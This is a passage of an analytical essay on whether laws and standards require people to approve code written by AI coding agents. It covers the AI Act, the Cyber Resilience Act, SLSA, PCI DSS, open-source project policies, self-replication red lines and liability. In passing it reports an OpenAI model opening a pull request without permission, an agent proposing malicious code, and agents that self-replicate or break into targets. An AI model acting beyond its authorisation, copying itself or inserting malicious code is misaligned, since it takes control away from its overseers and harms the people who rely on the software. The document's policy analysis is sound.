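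The Act applies only to AI systems, which infer from their input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) therefore exclude much ordinary software and automated decision-making. A refund service that follows fixed rules is ordinary software even if a coding agent wrote all of it. The agent itself is an AI system, but Article 14 covers it only if it is high-risk.

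Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator, describes two ways for a system to become high-risk. It can be a product, or a safety component of one, for which EU product law requires an outside assessment, as with some medical devices and machinery. It can also be intended for a purpose that the Act lists under one of eight sensitive areas. The law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* lists these areas, which include employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An AI system that ranks job applicants would be covered whether a person or an AI wrote its code, but a shop's refunds are not among the listed areas.

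The European Commission interprets critical infrastructure narrowly, although this looks like the area where an agent's unread code could do the most harm. Among the draft examples in its *Critical Infrastructure*, an AI system that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre is high-risk, while one that optimises the network or predicts its load is not. A system that forecasts imbalances in an electricity grid is also excluded. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could affect the grid's stability, but considers the link to harm indirect. By the same reasoning, an agent that maintains a cloud company's address system would probably fall outside the category too, although the DynamoDB failure of October 2025 showed how far a fault in such a system can spread.

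Article 14 doesn't yet bind anyone. It was due to apply in the eight sensitive areas from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July and postponed it. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the sensitive areas and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product law. As of December 2026, there is therefore no record of compliance to examine.

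### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to much more software, because it covers hardware and software products whether or not they contain AI. It excludes most websites and independent cloud services, but when a product depends on an online service that its own manufacturer developed, the Act covers both. If the shop offered customers a phone app for claiming refunds, the Act could cover both the app and the refund microservice behind it. A free app could still be covered, because supplying free software can be a commercial activity if the company earns money through it in other ways.

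Manufacturers must supply products without "known exploitable vulnerabilities", keep a list of the main outside components, and carry out "effective and regular tests and reviews" of security. The Act doesn't require a person to do the reviews, so an AI reviewer could presumably satisfy it if the reviews were effective. It also doesn't require a review of each change, so the shop could merge 100 unread changes on Monday and have the product tested on Friday.

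The word "known" also gives companies a reason not to read their code, since a company that never reads it will know of fewer flaws. The duties to test and to identify vulnerabilities limit this incentive, but they don't specify how thoroughly a company has to look.

Where applicable, the Act requires security updates to install automatically by default, with an easy way to opt out, so code can go live without anyone on the customer's side approving it. This is sensible for most people, who would otherwise leave old flaws open for months. It also makes customers depend on the manufacturer's publishing accounts, and the Shai-Hulud worm spread by taking over such accounts.

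The Act is much clearer about responsibility than about review. Under the text adopted by the Council of the European Union, each manufacturer draws up a declaration that its product meets the requirements, and by doing so "shall assume responsibility" for compliance. This applies whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

Manufacturers of many products can carry out the assessment themselves. The Act sets stricter rules for products it classes as important, and software for managing privileged access, which StrongDM sells, is in the lower of the two important classes. A manufacturer in that class can assess its own product only if it fully applies recognised standards or holds a suitable certificate. Otherwise an outside body has to examine the product or the manufacturer's quality system. A company with StrongDM's methods might then have to persuade the outside body that its hidden scenarios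 are good enough, but that body wouldn't have to approve each later change.

The Act largely exempts volunteers. It doesn't apply to people who contribute code to open-source projects they aren't responsible for, or to software that its developers don't monetise. If a volunteer maintainer merges an agent's faulty change and a company builds the package into a product, the company is responsible for the product.

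Most of these duties start on 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. Those reports may eventually show whether products are getting less secure, but not whether anyone had read the code. The remaining rules apply to products already on the market in December 2027 only after a substantial modification. This threshold was easier to apply when software came out in yearly versions, because a team that deploys 100 small changes a day may cross it without any single change looking substantial.

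### Rules for developers of the most capable models

Other rules apply to the companies that build the models inside coding agents. These companies can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta declined to sign it. The code's safety chapter requires signatories to assess and reduce four risks, including loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A recital of the Act also lists models that copy themselves among the risks to consider. The code lets each company decide who approves its software changes.

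California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. The risks it defines include a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But a risk counts as catastrophic only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The pull request that an OpenAI model opened without permission was far below that threshold.

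New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly relies on published safety plans and incident reports. Both laws could expose a company whose agents repeatedly act without authority, but neither requires a person to approve an agent's code.

In September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could ask who approves an agent's changes, but the commitments concern how the companies govern themselves, and no court can enforce them.

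### Standards that call for a second person

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a voluntary standard that grades how well an organisation protects its software from tampering. Level 4, the highest level of its Source track, requires "two trusted persons to review all changes to protected branches", which normally include the main version of the code. This is meant to stop any one person from making a change that the organisation didn't intend.

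An AI reviewer wouldn't satisfy this rule on a natural reading. An early version of SLSA defines trusted persons as people with the authority to maintain a project, and describes a login that can be traced to a specific person, for example through a hardware security key. A bot's account doesn't identify a specific person in this way. However, the definition predates coding agents, so it may not settle whether an AI reviewer qualifies under the current version.

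The rule is less clear about the author. Fluid Attacks' *SLSA compliance*, in which a security company describes its own practice, treats a change as reviewed by two people once at least one trusted person has approved it. That makes sense if the author is the other person. But if an agent wrote the change and the developer who submitted it hasn't read it, a single approval means that only one person has seen the code.

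Many public projects would fail this test for most of their agents' changes, judging by Agarwal and colleagues' figures. Fluid Attacks' page is the company's own account of its procedure and doesn't show how many faulty changes the second person stops.

The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, has more force because card companies and banks impose it by contract on businesses that handle card data. Version 4.0.1 requires an organisation to review software written for its own use for vulnerabilities before releasing it. The review can be manual or automated. If it is manual, someone other than the author must do it, and management must approve the result. Neither condition applies to automated review.

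A separate requirement calls for documented approval by "authorized parties" of every change to a live system. For the refund service, this comes closest to a binding rule that someone must approve a release. An AI reviewer could do the security check, but treating a model as an authorised party would stretch the term, and the shop would have to defend that reading to an assessor. A manager who has never opened the code can still meet the requirement. If the payment provider handles all the card data, much of the standard may not apply to the shop.

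### What open-source projects ask of contributors

Open-source projects can't rely on an employer to make contributors careful, and several have written rules about AI. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, already required each contributor to sign a statement that they have the right to submit their code. Its guidance on coding assistants forbids an AI agent from adding that signature. The person submitting the change must review all the AI-generated code, add their own signature and take full responsibility. The guidance also asks for a line naming the AI tool.

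LLVM, a widely used collection of tools for building compilers, has a similar policy. Contributors must read and review everything a model produces before asking anyone else to look at it. Under the policy, the contributor is considered the author, however much of the work the model did, and agents may not act in the project's spaces without a person's approval. The policy is partly meant to protect maintainers' time, because a maintainer may need an hour to find out that a plausible change generated in a minute is wrong.

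Gentoo, a version of Linux that users build from source code, went further in April 2024, when its council forbade contributions made with the help of AI language tools, citing concerns about copyright, quality and ethics. The ban removes the question of who is responsible for AI-written code only if the project can recognise such code, which is doubtful because many contributors don't declare their agents' work.

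The Linux and LLVM rules also depend on honesty, because a maintainer can't see whether a contributor has read the code. But they don't give contributors the same reason to hide their use of an AI tool, and they give maintainers a simple test: asking the contributor to explain the change.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Must a person approve code before it goes live? | Could an AI reviewer be enough? |
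|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, from December 2027 | No | Not for the oversight it requires |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers selling in the EU, mostly from December 2027 | No | Probably, for security reviews |
| California's frontier law | Large AI developers | No | Not addressed |
| SLSA, level 4 | Organisations that adopt it | Yes, two people | Probably not |
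| PCI DSS | Businesses that handle card data | Authorised parties must approve | For the security check, but probably not the approval |
| Linux and LLVM policies | Contributors | Yes, starting with the submitter | No |
| Gentoo policy | Contributors | Bans AI-written code | No |

### Self-replication as a red line

Researchers have proposed stricter limits for AI systems that copy themselves than for code that no human has reviewed. The Asilomar AI Principles, drawn up at a conference in California in 2017, require "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems designed to improve or replicate themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity. They permit self-replication under these controls but don't specify what the controls should be.

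In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, signed a statement in Beijing that set red lines for AI. Under the first, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval ...". The limit also applies to building new systems of similar or greater ability.

Taken literally, the Beijing wording is broad. It concerns what a system is able to do, so developers could cross the line before any system had copied itself without being asked. The Fudan agents needed people to supply credentials and a machine, which arguably counts as assistance. Palisade's Qwen agents broke into their targets themselves, and fell short of the line only because researchers had instructed them to do it and had planted the weaknesses. SelfEvolve might cross it too, since it adds functions to itself without asking anyone. The statement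 sets no capability threshold, though the signatories were presumably thinking of more capable systems than a program that writes small functions.

Neither document binds anyone. Developers' own frameworks have more influence inside the companies, but the companies can rewrite them. In 2023, OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework treated model autonomy, including the ability to self-replicate, as one of four risks with defined levels. The April 2025 version kept AI self-improvement as a tracked risk but moved autonomous replication to a list of research topics, for which the company does not set the same kind of thresholds. There may have been good technical reasons for the change, but it illustrates the weakness of a limit that a company can change itself.

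### Liability for code that nobody read

If unread code causes harm, the law has to decide who pays. In its analysis of StrongDM, Stanford Law School argues that product liability, professional licensing and contractual warranties were not developed for software that no human has reviewed. If an access-control product let an intruder in because of an error in a module that only agents had seen, the injured customer might blame the three engineers who designed the process, the company that supplied the model, or the company that sold the product. According to the analysis, there is no settled way to divide responsibility among them.

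The analysis also finds that truthful disclosure would be of little use to customers. A seller could say that agents wrote the software, that other agents tested it against simulated services, and that its satisfaction score was above the company's threshold. But no industry standard defines a sufficient score, no audit method applies to this way of working, and procurement checklists don't cover whether the agents that write the code share blind spots with the agents that test it.

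Software companies also still use the disclaimers they used when people wrote and reviewed the code. Clauses meant to excuse flaws in human work now cover code that no person wrote or reviewed. The analysis suggests that a confident seller could instead offer a warranty based on its scenarios, scores and simulated services. This would probably meet resistance, according to the analysis, because insurers have no category for such software and investors would see the warranty as a liability the company had chosen to take on.

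The argument about contracts and disclosure is persuasive, but the claim that no regulatory framework addresses this kind of production goes too far. The Cyber Resilience Act makes the manufacturer responsible regardless of who read the code. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A person who suffers injury, property damage or loss of data from a defect can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless, and a disclaimer can't remove that right. The manufacturer is therefore liable for the defect even if nobody read the code, and evidence of human review would do little to help its defence.

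The directive protects individuals, not businesses, and doesn't cover purely financial losses. StrongDM's customers are companies, so they would still depend largely on their contracts, where the Stanford analysis is strongest. If the online shop's service underpays a refund, the shop owes the customer the rest, whoever wrote the code. Whether the shop can recover anything from the company behind the coding agent will depend on that company's terms.

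### Whether required approval becomes a formality

Lawmakers have assumed a benefit from human oversight that nobody has measured well. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, goes further and objects that the Act relies on oversight although there is no evidence that it works. That is too strong as a general claim, since people do sometimes stop bad changes. During AISI's exercise, for example, an open-source maintainer refused the malicious code that an agent proposed. Dhanorkar and colleagues also criticise governance frameworks for assuming that oversight is feasible without examining what it involves. They add that most research on the subject either is conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks.

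A rule can also make the problem worse. If approval fatigue sets in, reviewers will read less of each change while the company's records still show full compliance. Article 14 addresses automation bias, but it only requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it, which may not stop them from over-relying on the system.

Supporters of mandatory approval can reply that it makes a named person responsible for each change, even when it finds few faults. That person has a reason to ask questions, and others know whom to ask if the change fails. eu-LISA's *Generative AI in Software Development*, a June 2026 report from the agency that runs the EU's large border and migration databases, takes a similar position. It accepts that AI tools may do some of the reviewing but holds that the people responsible for the code's security and performance must decide whether to trust those tools.

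The agency also recommends mandatory review of AI-generated code, using automated analysis tools and a separate check for typical AI mistakes such as passwords written into the code. One reason it gives for keeping human experts involved is an experiment in which the number of vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after models revised their own code for five rounds. The result suggests that agents shouldn't be left to improve their code alone, but the experiment didn't test whether requiring human approval would have caught the added flaws.

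The reply about responsibility also has a weakness, because a law can make a company responsible without requiring any individual to approve anything, as the Cyber Resilience Act does. Requiring an individual's signature can also put responsibility on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system that they had little power to control. A junior engineer who must approve 100 changes a day, and whose manager complains about delays, is in that position.

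Mandatory approval therefore makes most sense when it is combined with company liability, limited to a small number of consequential changes, and assigned to someone with the time to examine each change and the authority to refuse it. To check whether approval had become a formality, regulators could require companies to plant faulty changes among the real ones and report how many the approvers refused. Some companies test their staff in a similar way by sending them fake phishing emails.
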